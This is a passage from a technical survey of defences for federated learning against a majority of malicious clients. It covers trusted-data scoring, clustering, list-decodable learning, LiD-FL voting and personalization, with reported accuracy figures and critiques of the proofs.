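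Here $f_0$ is the model's loss on the trusted data and $\nabla f_0(w)$ is its gradient at the current parameters. The first term estimates how much the update would lower that loss, and the second penalises long updates. If the gradient has length 1 and ρ is 0.1, an update of length 1 with a similarity of 0.5 to the downhill direction scores 0.4. The same update made ten times longer scores −5. FLTrust would treat the two identically because it rescales them. According to Mai and colleagues, Zeno++ also rescales updates, to the length of the server's gradient, and accepts those that score above a fixed threshold.

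*Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) avoids choosing a threshold. The server measures the loss of every client's model on trusted data, splits the models into a low-loss group and a high-loss group, and averages only the low-loss group. This does not require knowing how many attackers there are.

They argue that an honest server and one honest client are enough. Suppose that the loss on trusted data, $f_S$, never differs from the true loss $f$ by more than δ, and that the server keeps only the model with the lowest $f_S$. That model scores at least as well as the average honest client's model, so with $h$ honest clients

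$$f(w_{t+1}) \le f_S(w_{t+1}) + \delta \le \frac{1}{h}\sum_{i\ \text{honest}} f_S(w_{t+1}^i) + \delta \le \frac{1}{h}\sum_{i\ \text{honest}} f(w_{t+1}^i) + 2\delta$$

The final expression does not include the attackers' models, so their number has no effect. However, this argument applies to a server that keeps one model, whereas the proposed method averages a group of models.

The experiments had five attackers among ten clients, all with IID data, so they do not test a lone honest client. With label flipping, the new method reached 98.4% accuracy on MNIST and 64.9% on CIFAR-10, compared with 36.7% and 31.8% for plain averaging. Multi-Krum did about as well on CIFAR-10, at 65.1%, but reached only 49.8% on MNIST. The trusted dataset was also large. Judging by how Kritharakis and colleagues split the data, the server had 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, as many as each client.

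Attackers can also exploit the sorting into two groups. Suppose three honest models each have a loss of 0.5 and six attackers' models each have a loss of 2.5. If a seventh attacker sends a useless model with a loss of 50, the sorting puts that model alone in the high group and the other nine in the low group. The server then averages those nine models, six of which come from attackers. The tests did not cover this case because the attackers in them acted independently.

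FedSV, another recent system, similarly tests clients' models on clean validation data and keeps those with a positive effect, as *FedGuard* describes it.

### Working with poor or very few examples

Trusted examples may differ from clients' data, especially if the operator has to create them. Mai and colleagues tested such a mismatch with 900 server examples per task. For handwritten letters and digits, they generated characters in a cursive computer font. For CIFAR-10, they took images from another collection, which had no frogs, one of CIFAR-10's classes. Training on the server's examples alone reached at most about 22% accuracy on either task.

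Their server uses the examples twice. In each round it scores 20 clients' updates and drops the worse half, then takes the geometric median of the rest and limits its length. Finally, it trains the resulting model a little further on its own examples. The table gives accuracy with 60% attackers, half of them flipping labels and half reversing their updates, on moderately non-IID data:

| What the server does with its examples | Letters and digits | CIFAR-10 |
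|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.1% | 9.0% |
| Trains on them | 6.0% | 9.9% |
| Filters updates | 2.2% | 9.9% |
| Both | 74.7% | 52.9% |
| Nothing, and nobody attacks | 85.8% | 73.8% |

Neither use of the examples worked by itself. The filter can restore the honest majority that the geometric median needs. A cohort of 20 contains 12 attackers on average, and dropping ten of them would leave two attackers and eight honest clients. Even if the filter never makes a mistake, dropping half of the updates can restore an honest majority only if attackers make up less than 75% of the cohort.

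The method also needs tuning. When the researchers halved the weight on the server's own training, accuracy on letters and digits fell from 74.7% to 20.7%. With more skewed client data, the best accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 44.6%.

*FedGuard* uses far fewer examples, 0.01% of the dataset, which is six or seven images for MNIST. The server sends these images to every client, and each client must train on many copies along with its own data. An honest client's model should then be very confident about these images, while poisoning tends to reduce that confidence.

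Before federated training starts, the server simulates 100 clients, some honest and some using known attacks. It picks one simulated honest model as a reference and measures how much the other models' confidence on the shared images differs from the reference model's. The server uses these measurements to train a classifier that labels real clients as honest or malicious in each round.

In the test with 27 attackers among 30 clients, FedGuard reached 92.9% accuracy on MNIST and 87.3% on German traffic signs with very skewed data, compared with 97.3% and 99.2% for plain averaging without an attack. FLTrust reached 27.4% and 0.3%, but it had the same handful of examples, and six or seven images cannot cover ten digits. LFR, which drops the models with the worst loss, nearly matched FedGuard on traffic signs, at 86.7% with equally few examples, but failed on MNIST. LFR also had the advantage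 of being given the number of attackers. In a test with seven attackers and one honest client, FedGuard never accepted an attacker in ten rounds.

Attackers receive the shared images too, so they can train on them properly and poison everything else. The classifier was also trained only on attacks that the server simulated. The tests include no attacker who tries to exploit either weakness.

### When the trusted data would be enough

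If the trusted dataset is large enough, an operator could train on it directly, with no risk from attackers. *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization* (Shestakov, Aletov and Beznosikov, 2026) measures what federated training adds to training on the trusted data alone. Its method, Grad-BANT, uses a score much like Zeno's but smooths the clients' weights over several rounds.

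It also compresses updates to reduce communication. A Johnson–Lindenstrauss transform multiplies a long list of numbers by a random matrix to produce a shorter list, while nearly preserving the lengths of updates and the angles between them. The server can therefore compare compressed updates with its own compressed gradient. When 60% of clients flipped labels and updates were compressed to a tenth of their size, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 83.8%. It was 54.6% when clients instead sent a random tenth of the numbers in their updates, which distorts the comparison much more.

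In the next test, six of ten clients flipped labels and the data were IID:

| Trusted images | Trained on these alone, best accuracy | Grad-BANT, best accuracy | Grad-BANT, after the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 28.7% | 84.4% | 68.3% |
| 500 | 43.9% | 84.1% | 67.4% |
| 1,000 | 54.2% | 83.9% | 62.2% |
| 1,500 | 60.9% | 84.0% | 83.5% |
| 2,000 | 65.3% | 83.8% | 83.8% |

The paper's text gives higher figures for Grad-BANT than its table does, 89.4% with 100 images and 91.3% with 1,500. The table's figures are more plausible, because in the paper's main comparison the method reached only 91.0% with no attackers and twice as many rounds. With either set of figures, training with four honest clients gave much better results than a small trusted dataset alone, even though attackers outnumbered them.

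As the last column shows, with 1,000 images or fewer, accuracy peaked and then fell by 16 to 22 percentage points, so the operator would need to keep the model from the peak. Testing models on separate trusted examples would help identify it. The operator can also use these examples to check whether federated training is worthwhile, by comparing its model with one trained on the trusted data alone. With a hundred test examples, the margin of error is roughly seven points, which is small enough to detect the large gains in the table but not a gain of two or three points.

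Shestakov and colleagues also proved a guarantee that holds with as few as one honest client. It requires the trusted gradient $\nabla f_0$ to approximate the honest clients' average gradient $\nabla f$ at every set of parameters:

$$\|\nabla f_0(w) - \nabla f(w)\|^2 \le \eta_0 + \eta_1\|\nabla f(w)\|^2, \qquad \eta_1 < 1$$

The number of rounds needed grows with the ratio of all clients to honest ones, which is 2.5 with 60% attackers and 10 with 90%. More rounds do not remove the error from $\eta_0$, the part of the mismatch that remains even at the honest clients' best model. The guarantee therefore depends on how representative the trusted data are, and the attacker share affects only the number of rounds.

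### When honest clients disagree with the reference

Judging updates against a trusted dataset can exclude honest clients whose updates differ from the server's, much as a hostile majority can. For example, ten honest clients might each hold one class of images, with each class affecting a different part of the model. If the trusted dataset has equal numbers from every class, each client's update has a similarity of 0.32 to the server's, and all the clients have equal weight. If 60% of the trusted examples come from one class and the rest are spread evenly across the others, the similarity is 0.98 for that class's client and 0.07 for each of the other clients.

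FLTrust would then give the first client 60% of the weight in the average. In this simplified case, every client's weight equals its class's share of the trusted dataset, regardless of how common the class is among clients. A client whose class is missing from the trusted dataset has a trust score of zero in every round. This could happen to a hospital that treats a rare disease if the server has no examples of that disease.

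Cao and colleagues measured the effect by filling the trusted dataset with more and more examples of a single class. The table gives the error with 100 trusted examples, for no attack and for the attack designed against FLTrust with 20% attackers:

| Trusted examples from one class | Skewed MNIST, no attack | Skewed MNIST, attack | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (balanced) | 5% | 6% | 18% | 20% |
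| 40% | 6% | 8% | 18% | 27% |
| 60% | 8% | 13% | 21% | 68% |
| 80% | 11% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 100% | 80% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

FLTrust tolerates a moderate imbalance in its trusted dataset, but a dataset that works without an attack may fail during an attack. On CIFAR-10 with a 60% imbalance, the error without an attack is only three points higher than with balanced data, but the gap widens under attack.

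Missing classes in the trusted data also harmed Grad-BANT more than a change in image style. With 60% of clients flipping labels and 1,500 trusted images, turning those images grey lowered the best accuracy only from 84.0% to 83.1%. When the trusted images covered five of the ten classes, accuracy peaked at 82.8% but ended at 63.6%. With two classes, it never exceeded 16%. This suggests that an operator with a limited budget should first collect a few examples of every class.

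Honest clients' updates can also differ from a reasonable reference because their own data are skewed. In Mai and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 with 30% attackers, the geometric median alone reached 66.1% accuracy. Filtering updates with the server's examples first, without the extra server training, lowered accuracy to 56.6% when the server dropped the half with the worst scores, and to 43.2% when it dropped updates that pointed away from its own. The researchers attribute the loss to the filters removing honest clients. Adding the server training raised these results to 69.9% and 66.8%, respectively.

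The filter based on direction can reject every client. On letters and digits with no attackers, accuracy was 85.5% without this filter and 61.1% with it, at one setting of the server training. The server had trained the model to fit its own examples, and it then rejected the updates of all the clients it sampled, so learning stopped. The filter that always drops half of the updates cannot stall this way, because it keeps the other half.

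These errors would matter more if the server kept a record of them. Mai and colleagues suggest, as future work, counting how often the server leaves each client out and using that count as a sign of malice. The server would leave out an honest client in every round if the client's class were missing from the trusted data, and AFA's blocking rule would then ban that client in round six, even without any attackers.

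### Attacks that agree with the reference

An attacker who knows the defence can send updates that point partly in the direction of the server's update. If an update's cosine similarity to the server's is 0.1, its component at right angles to the server's is 99.5% of its length. FLTrust limits the weight of each update, but a large majority of attackers can send enough of them to control the average. Each round then improves the model slightly on the trusted examples, while the attackers move it almost freely in a direction that those examples do not test.

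Backdoors should be hard to detect with trusted data, because the trusted examples do not contain the trigger. Yet Cao and colleagues found that the backdoor success rate against FLTrust was close to zero on skewed MNIST, even when 95% of clients were attackers. Those attackers used an existing method that enlarges updates, which FLTrust's rescaling directly counters. The result does not show how FLTrust would perform against a backdoor designed to stay close to the server's update.

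Shestakov and colleagues compared trusted-data methods under several attacks on CIFAR-10. The table gives the best accuracy each method reached:

| Attack | Attacker share | Plain averaging | FLTrust | Zeno | Grad-BANT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 91.7% | 76.7% | 91.9% | 91.0% |
| Flipped labels | 60% | 27.6% | 70.4% | 36.1% | 86.2% |
| Each attacker reverses its update | 60% | 33.1% | 59.4% | 85.9% | 87.8% |
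| Random updates | 40% | 13.2% | 10.0% | 10.5% | 62.0% |
| Honest average, shifted slightly | 60% | 14.5% | 10.0% | 10.1% | 53.9% |
| Honest average, reversed | 70% | 10.0% | 10.1% | 12.4% | 82.7% |

The slight shift was the hardest attack for Grad-BANT. It keeps each parameter within the normal spread of honest updates, so the malicious updates can look acceptable to the server. TS-finetuned, another method in the same comparison, reached 90.3% against this attack, so not every defence shares this weakness.

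FLTrust's results here are hard to reconcile with its design. A reversed honest average should have a negative similarity to the server's update, so FLTrust should give it no weight. Without an attack, FLTrust also scored 15 points below plain averaging, whereas Cao and colleagues found a gap of two points on CIFAR-10. Different settings may explain much of this, and a direct replication would be useful.

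Trusted data were not necessary against every attack. Centred clipping, which limits how far any update can pull the average from a reference point, reached 89.7% accuracy when 60% of clients flipped labels. It was combined with averaging clients' updates in small groups. Simple label flipping on IID data may be far from the worst case, in which the server cannot identify the honest group from updates alone.

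### Privacy and the source of the examples

*MUDGUARD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) argues that using a trusted dataset violates federated learning's basic premise that nobody has to share local data. It objects specifically to FLTrust and Zeno++, which it says need examples from the same distribution as the clients' data.

The objection is strongest if the examples have to come from clients. Cao and colleagues expect the operator to produce them instead. They give the example of Google asking employees to type with its phone keyboard, and suggest hiring people to label digits. The synthetic letters in Mai and colleagues' tests did not come from clients either. In these cases, the server can hold trusted data without learning anything about its users.

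However, employees may not type like the public, and nobody can write realistic records of a rare disease without access to patients. Federated learning is often most needed for tasks where representative examples are hardest to obtain elsewhere. A hospital could volunteer a few records with patients' consent, but the operator would then have to trust that hospital. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that FLTrust may fail if an insider poisons the trusted dataset or the operator collects it from the internet.

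Like FoolsGold, these defences normally require the server to see individual updates, but cryptography can reduce this exposure. The EIFFeL system runs checks such as FLTrust's inside a secure aggregation protocol, so the server can apply them without reading the updates.

### Tolerating a majority without trusted data

Some systems claim to withstand a malicious majority without any trusted examples. They have to rely on another assumption instead.

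In *FedAMM*, Gai, Wang and colleagues observed that when attackers are the majority, malicious models have more similar sets of critical parameters than honest models do. Critical parameters are those that contribute most and least to a model's performance. The defence assumes that this pattern holds. The server groups similar models, scores each group by its critical parameters, keeps the group with the lowest score and adds a little noise to weaken any remaining backdoor.

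When 80% of clients were attackers, the backdoor succeeded 1.1% of the time on MNIST and 5.5% on CIFAR-10. The attackers did not know how the defence worked. The defence is designed only for backdoors planted through training data, and like FoolsGold, it could fail if attackers deliberately made their models differ in the features that the server compares.

Gai and colleagues cite earlier research by Han and colleagues that found the opposite pattern, in which honest models shared critical parameters and malicious ones did not. If the pattern reverses when attackers become the majority, a server may need to know which group is larger before it can tell which one to drop. However, Gai and colleagues report good results across different proportions of attackers.

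MUDGUARD sorts clients into groups with similar updates, without trying to identify which are attackers. It averages each group separately and returns each average only to that group's members. Even if attackers form the largest group, they receive their own poisoned model and the honest clients receive a different one. This defence relies on honest and malicious clients falling into different groups, and on honest clients being similar enough to stay in one group.

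The defence subtracts the average update from each client's update and computes the cosine similarity of every pair. It then groups clients into dense clusters according to how alike their patterns of similarity to all the other clients are. On MNIST with 90% attackers, the honest clients' model reached 93.7% to 97.1% accuracy under seven attacks, compared with 96.9% when the same number of honest clients trained without attackers. The highest backdoor success rate was 9.3%.

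Sorting errors can still hurt honest clients. In tests with 60% attackers, the rate of correct sorting ranged from 83% to 100%, depending on the attack and dataset. An honest client placed in the wrong group receives a poisoned model. An honest client with unusual data may match no group and be left out of the honest clients' average. Wang and colleagues found that errors were most common early in training, before the attackers' updates had clearly diverged.

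MUDGUARD hides individual updates by splitting them among at least three servers, most of which must be honest. For a large image model, this raised the time per round from about 24 to 48 seconds and communication from 758 to 5,909 megabytes.

The separate models suit hospitals that want a model for their own use, because each honest hospital receives one automatically. An operator who wants to release a single model to new users still has to find out which group trained the right model.

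## Keeping several models instead of one

An operator who cannot tell which group trained the right model can use list-decodable learning, which keeps a short list of models that includes a good one. This guarantee can hold even when most clients are attackers and the server has no trusted data.

### How long the list must be

Charikar and colleagues credit the idea to work on clustering by Balcan, Blum and Vempala in 2008. Their own result on averages carries over to federated learning if each update counts as a data point. Suppose a share γ of the updates are honest, with a standard deviation of at most σ in every direction. The algorithm returns a number of candidates proportional to 1/γ, and the best one lies within roughly

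$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\gamma)}{\gamma}}$$

of the true average, leaving out a constant factor. At γ = 0.2 this is 3.4σ. Picking an honest update at random could be much worse, because in a model with 10,000 parameters a typical honest update can be 100σ from the average.

The algorithm gives every update its own estimate of the average but forces all the estimates into a small region. Attackers can affect the honest estimates only by stretching this region, and the algorithm can detect and remove those who stretch it a lot. It then groups the remaining estimates and returns one per group. The guarantee requires at least $d/\gamma$ updates for a model with $d$ parameters. With 10,000 parameters and γ = 0.2, that means 50,000 clients, so the guarantee does not cover a neural network trained by a few hospitals.

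The list cannot be much shorter than 1/γ, because attackers can form about that many groups of equal size, as in the earlier example with five groups. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* uses a counting argument to show that it also need not be much longer. If the candidates are far enough apart, at least half of each candidate's supporters support no other candidate, and these supporters make up at least γ/2 of all the data. These shares cannot add up to more than 1, so there are at most 2/γ candidates. *List-Decodable Mean Estimation via Iterative Multi-Filtering* (2020) uses this fact to shorten a long list by keeping a candidate only if it is far from all those already kept.

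*List-Decodable Robust Mean Estimation and Learning Mixtures of Spherical Gaussians* (2017) proved that even if honest data follow a bell curve, the best candidate in a short list can be off by about $\sqrt{\log(1/\gamma)}$ standard deviations. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) shows that a longer list can reduce this error. For an error of ε standard deviations, the list needs about $\exp(\log^2(1/\gamma)/\varepsilon^2)$ candidates, with an unspecified constant in the exponent. If that constant were 1, a server with γ = 0.25 would need 7 candidates for an error of one standard deviation and about 2,200 for an error of half a standard deviation.

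Other work uses the fact that each client supplies a batch of examples, which are either all honest or all suspect. *Efficient List-Decodable Regression using Batches* (Das, Jain and colleagues, 2022) gave the first efficient method of this kind for linear regression, with a list whose length is proportional to 1/γ². *Batch List-Decodable Linear Regression via Higher Moments* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2025) reduced this to 1/γ, so at γ = 0.1 the list shrinks from about 100 candidates to about 10, ignoring constants. This second method keeps a candidate only if it fits some share γ of the batches better than every distant candidate does. Both methods assume access to the clients' examples, so a federated version would need clients to do part of the calculation.

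### Choosing with a little trusted data

Charikar and colleagues use the term "semi-verified" for learning from a large untrusted dataset and a few verified examples. The number of verified examples needed to choose a candidate from the list grows only with the logarithm of the list's length, so about 31 would be enough in the example with 2,200 candidates, again ignoring constants. For a model with 10,000 parameters, estimating the average equally well from verified examples alone would take about 40,000 of them.

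Conversely, a method that needs $k$ verified examples can produce a list of models without any, by running on many random sets of $k$ untrusted examples. Each set is entirely honest with probability $\gamma^k$, so about $(1/\gamma)^k$ sets should include one that is. At $\gamma = 0.2$ and $k = 3$, this gives a list of 125 models.

*High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers* (Zhao and Wan, 2023) combines the clients' updates and the trusted examples directly, without keeping a list. Attackers who form separate groups make the updates vary unusually widely along a few directions. The server removes some of the updates that stand out most in those directions. It then estimates the average from the trusted examples along the directions that still vary most, and from the clients' updates along all the others. The trusted examples are therefore needed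 for only a few directions instead of every parameter.

Attackers must not see the trusted examples. Suppose the honest updates are at 5 and the trusted examples give an estimate of 4, which is imprecise because there are few examples. Attackers who know the estimate can send 3. Both groups are then equally far from it, so the server can't use it to tell which group is honest.

### How LiD-FL works

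Liu, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *LiD-FL*, apply the idea of a list to federated learning without giving the server any data. The server keeps $q$ models, and the clients vote on which ones to keep. Each round has five steps:

1. The server picks one model from the list and one client, both at random, and sends the model to the client.
2. The client trains the model on its own data and returns an update. An attacker can return anything.
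3. The server adds the updated model to the list and keeps the old version too, so the list now has $q + 1$ models.
4. The server sends the whole list to every client. Each honest client measures every model's loss on its own data and votes for the lowest. Attackers vote as they like.
5. The server drops the model with the fewest votes.

This vote does not need an honest majority. If $m$ clients cast one vote each for $q + 1$ models, the average is $m/(q+1)$ votes per model. The model in last place cannot have more than the average, so any model with more than $m/(q+1)$ votes survives. A model that all honest clients vote for has at least $\gamma m$ votes, so it survives if

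$$\gamma > \frac{1}{q+1}$$

This holds whenever $q$ is at least $\lfloor 1/\gamma \rfloor$, which is 1/γ rounded down.

If 30 of 100 clients are honest, 1/γ is 3.33, so the server keeps three models and the clients vote on four. To eliminate the model with the 30 honest votes, the attackers would have to give each of the other three at least 30 votes. That takes 90 votes, and they have 70. If the server kept only two models and the clients voted on three, the attackers would need only 60 votes and could eliminate the honest clients' choice.

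The server therefore needs to know a lower limit on γ. If it keeps three models but only 20 of 100 clients are honest, the 80 attackers can give every other model at least 26 votes and eliminate the honest clients' choice. Keeping more models is safer but slows training. The best model improves reliably only if the server picks both that model and an honest client, which happens with probability at least $\gamma/q$. At γ = 0.3 and $q = 3$, this is one round in ten.

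### The convergence theorem

Liu and colleagues proved that the best model in the list approaches the best possible one. Let $f$ be the average loss over honest clients, $w^*$ the parameters that minimise it, and $w_T$ the best model in the list after $T$ rounds. With probability at least $1 - \delta T$,

$$\mathbb{E}[f(w_T)-f(w^*)] \;\le\; e^{-\frac{\mu}{L}\cdot\frac{\gamma}{q}(1-\delta)\,T}\;\mathbb{E}[f(w_0)-f(w^*)] + \varepsilon$$

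Here μ and $L$ are the smallest and largest curvature of the loss, and δ is the chance that a vote goes wrong in one round. More rounds shrink the first term but not ε. Noise in training and in clients' measurements of loss causes ε, which is proportional to $q/\gamma$ and so is six times as large at γ = 0.3 as at γ = 0.6.

The theorem assumes that honest clients' data are IID and that the loss is strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards everywhere. The convexity assumption rules out neural networks. Honest clients must also measure loss accurately enough to vote the same way, and there must be enough of them to outweigh occasional mistakes.

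The paper's condition on the number of clients appears to be too weak, because its proof omits a square from a standard probability bound. For γ = 0.3, $q = 3$, loss measurements that are accurate 99% of the time, and a 1% chance of any failed vote over 1,500 rounds, the published condition requires about 160 clients and the corrected one about 1,200. The corrected figure is conservative, so fewer clients may be enough.

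### When honest clients split their votes

If two models are almost equally good, honest clients may split their votes between them. With 30 honest clients among 100, each model might get 15 votes while the attackers give 35 to each of two bad models. The server then drops one of the good models, but the other survives because only one is dropped per round. If the honest clients agree in the next round, that model has 30 votes and is safe. The theorem covers this case because it defines success as keeping a model almost as good as the best one.

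Lasting disagreement among honest clients is more dangerous. Suppose 15 honest clients are children's hospitals and 15 are adult hospitals, and each group prefers its own model. The server drops the adult model. An attacker then submits a model that is slightly better for adults than the children's model but useless for children. The adult hospitals vote for it, so the children's model has only 15 votes. The attackers can easily give every other model more votes than that.

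If honest clients form $g$ equal groups that never agree, each group needs more than $1/(q+1)$ of the votes to be protected, so $q$ must be at least $\lfloor g/\gamma \rfloor$. For the two groups of hospitals, this means six models instead of three. The server would then pick a given group's model and one of its members in only 2.5% of rounds. Liu and colleagues leave non-IID data to future work.

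Voting also offers little protection against backdoors, because honest clients may vote for a backdoored model that has a low loss on their data.

### Tests with up to 80% attackers

Liu and colleagues tested LiD-FL with 35 clients and IID data, against label flipping and five attacks in which attackers wrote their own updates. None of these attacks was a backdoor. Attackers also voted for the model with the highest loss. The table shows the accuracy of LiD-FL, plain averaging, the median, the geometric median and an average that limits the length of updates, each under the attack that harmed it most.

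| Task and model | Attacker share | LiD-FL | Best of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST, logistic regression | 40% | 57% | 24% |
| FEMNIST, logistic regression | 60% | 55% | 2% |
| FEMNIST, logistic regression | 80% | 49% | 1% |
| FEMNIST, neural network | 40% | 74% | 5% |
| FEMNIST, neural network | 60% | 71% | 1% |
| FEMNIST, neural network | 80% | 58% | 1% |
| CIFAR-10, neural network | 60% | 50% | 9% |

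The neural-network results with 80% attackers are doubtful. For three of the other methods, and for LiD-FL under four of the six attacks, they match the results with 60% attackers exactly, including the spread between runs, which suggests a copying error. The logistic regression results are better evidence that LiD-FL works when only seven of 35 clients are honest.

LiD-FL was not the best method against every attack. When 60% of clients sent random noise, logistic regression reached 62% accuracy with plain averaging and 55% with LiD-FL, probably because random updates largely cancel out when averaged. With the same share of attackers, lists of two to five models gave similar accuracy, and results from longer lists usually varied less between runs.

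All of LiD-FL's reported results are for the most accurate model in the final list, which the researchers found by testing every model on the clients' data. These results show that the list still contained a good model, but not that an operator would have chosen it.

### What it costs to keep every client

LiD-FL removes models but never clients. An honest client whose model loses a vote keeps its own vote and is just as likely to be picked in the next round, so repeated losses cannot get it banned. Adding a reputation score based on the votes would again allow honest clients to be banned, because they often vote against the majority.

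Training is slow with this method because only one client trains in each round, and many rounds achieve nothing. The FEMNIST tests ran for 1,500 rounds. With 80% attackers and five models, about 60 of those rounds would have paired the best model with an honest client. Liu and colleagues also tried having many clients train at once. The server sorted their updates into groups and used the average of one group, chosen at random. With 60% attackers flipping labels, one version raised logistic regression's accuracy from 56% to 61%.

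Sending several models also requires a lot of data. If a model is 10 megabytes, sending four per round for 1,500 rounds comes to 60 gigabytes per client. Clients that store the earlier models would need to download only the new one each round, or 15 gigabytes in total. Secure aggregation cannot hide the update, since there is only one per round.

Every client has to vote in every round, which suits hospitals better than phones. If 10 of the 30 honest clients were offline while all 70 attackers were connected, honest clients would cast 22% of the votes, below the 25% that a list of three models requires.

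Once training ends, a hospital can test the models on its own patients and use the best one. An operator who wants to release one model to the public cannot rely on the votes, because attackers may have cast most of theirs for a bad model. The operator could instead test the models on trusted examples. About a hundred would usually be enough to tell a model with 70% accuracy from one with 50%. The operator could also ask a trusted client to choose. Kritharakis and colleagues similarly suggest that a trusted client could temporarily act as the server.

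### Letting clients choose their own partners

An honest client can trust its own data, so it can use them to decide whom to learn from. Werner, He and colleagues (2023) give every client its own model in *Provably Personalized and Robust Federated Learning*. In each round, a client sends its model to all the others, which return the gradients they compute on their data. The client then updates its model using mainly the gradients close to its own.

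They tested this on MNIST with four groups of 75 clients, where each group labelled the digits differently. For any one group, 75% of clients therefore had the wrong labels. A single shared model reached 22.2% accuracy, clients that trained alone 75.2%, clients that chose their partners 77.0%, and clients that knew their true group 85.1%. Choosing partners avoided nearly all the harm from the other groups but gained little over training alone.

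In another test, Werner and colleagues added 50 attackers to each group of 50 honest clients. Accuracy remained high, but the attackers sent very large or reversed gradients, which are easy to distinguish from honest ones. The method's guarantee holds only if the attackers' share of all clients is at most a fixed fraction of the share in the honest client's own group, so it does not cover a majority of attackers. This limit is needed because attackers can send gradients just close enough for the client to keep using them. The method also needs about a million exchanges per round for 1,000 clients, although a simpler version that sends everything through the server needs only 1,000.

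More recent methods let clients change partners more freely. *Adaptive collaboration for online personalized distributed learning with heterogeneous clients* (2025) lets each client choose partners based on their current gradients, without assuming fixed groups. Its theory assumes exact gradients, and it does not cover training where only some clients take part in each round. *Trust-Aware Topology Learning for Dynamic Decentralized Federated Learning under Adversaries* (2026) describes related methods for networks without a server, in which clients test incoming models on their own data or compare them with their own model. It also considers whether clients can trust the network information they use to find partners.

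A client can also mix its own training with the group's. Allouah, El Mrini and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Personalization in Federated Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Clients*, have each client minimise

$$(1-\lambda)\,f_{\text{own}} + \lambda\,f_{\text{honest}}$$

where λ = 0 means training alone and λ = 1 means full collaboration. The client can only estimate the second term, because it does not know who is honest. For the simple task of estimating an average, they derived the value of λ that minimises their limit on the error. It falls as clients' data become more varied and as attackers become more numerous. Even if all honest clients have the same distribution, it is at most about $1/(1+\kappa)$, where κ is the coefficient introduced earlier that measures how far an aggregation rule can stray from the honest average.

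Combining this with the lowest possible κ, which is $\beta/(1-2\beta)$, gives

$$\lambda \le \frac{1-2\beta}{1-\beta}$$

Attackers cannot affect a model that a client trains alone, but a client with little data may train a poor one. When attackers were a quarter of 600 clients, the right mixture had half the error of training alone. The calculation gives 0.89 with 10% attackers, 0.33 with 40%, 0.04 with 49% and zero at one half, so it favours training alone as attackers approach a majority, unless the client has some other way to tell who is honest.

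### Why a majority vote among models does not help

Ensemble methods also train several models, but combine their predictions into one answer. In *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients*, Cao, Jia and Gong (2021) train each model on a random set of $k$ clients. The ensemble then assigns each example the label that its models predict most often.

Suppose that without attackers, a share $p_y$ of the models vote for the winning label and $p_z$ for the runner-up. If $m$ of the $n$ clients then become attackers, the share of models with at least one attacker in their training set is

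$$A = 1 - \binom{n-m}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

In the worst case, all of these models switch from the winner to the runner-up, which reduces the gap between the two by $2A$. The prediction is therefore certain to stay the same only if $p_y - p_z > 2A$. The gap is at most 1, so the guarantee disappears once half of the models include an attacker, even if every model originally agreed.

With one client per model, this happens when half of the clients are attackers. Larger sets reach the limit sooner:

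| Clients per model | Attacker share at which the guarantee disappears |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 5 | 13% |
| 10 | 7% |

With 20 attackers among 1,000 clients and ten clients per model, Cao, Jia and Gong guaranteed a correct answer for 88% of MNIST test images. They proved that no stronger guarantee is possible without further assumptions about how the models are trained.

LiD-FL can tolerate more attackers because its vote only decides which model to drop. Honest clients with 30% of the votes can keep a model out of last place among four but cannot make it win.
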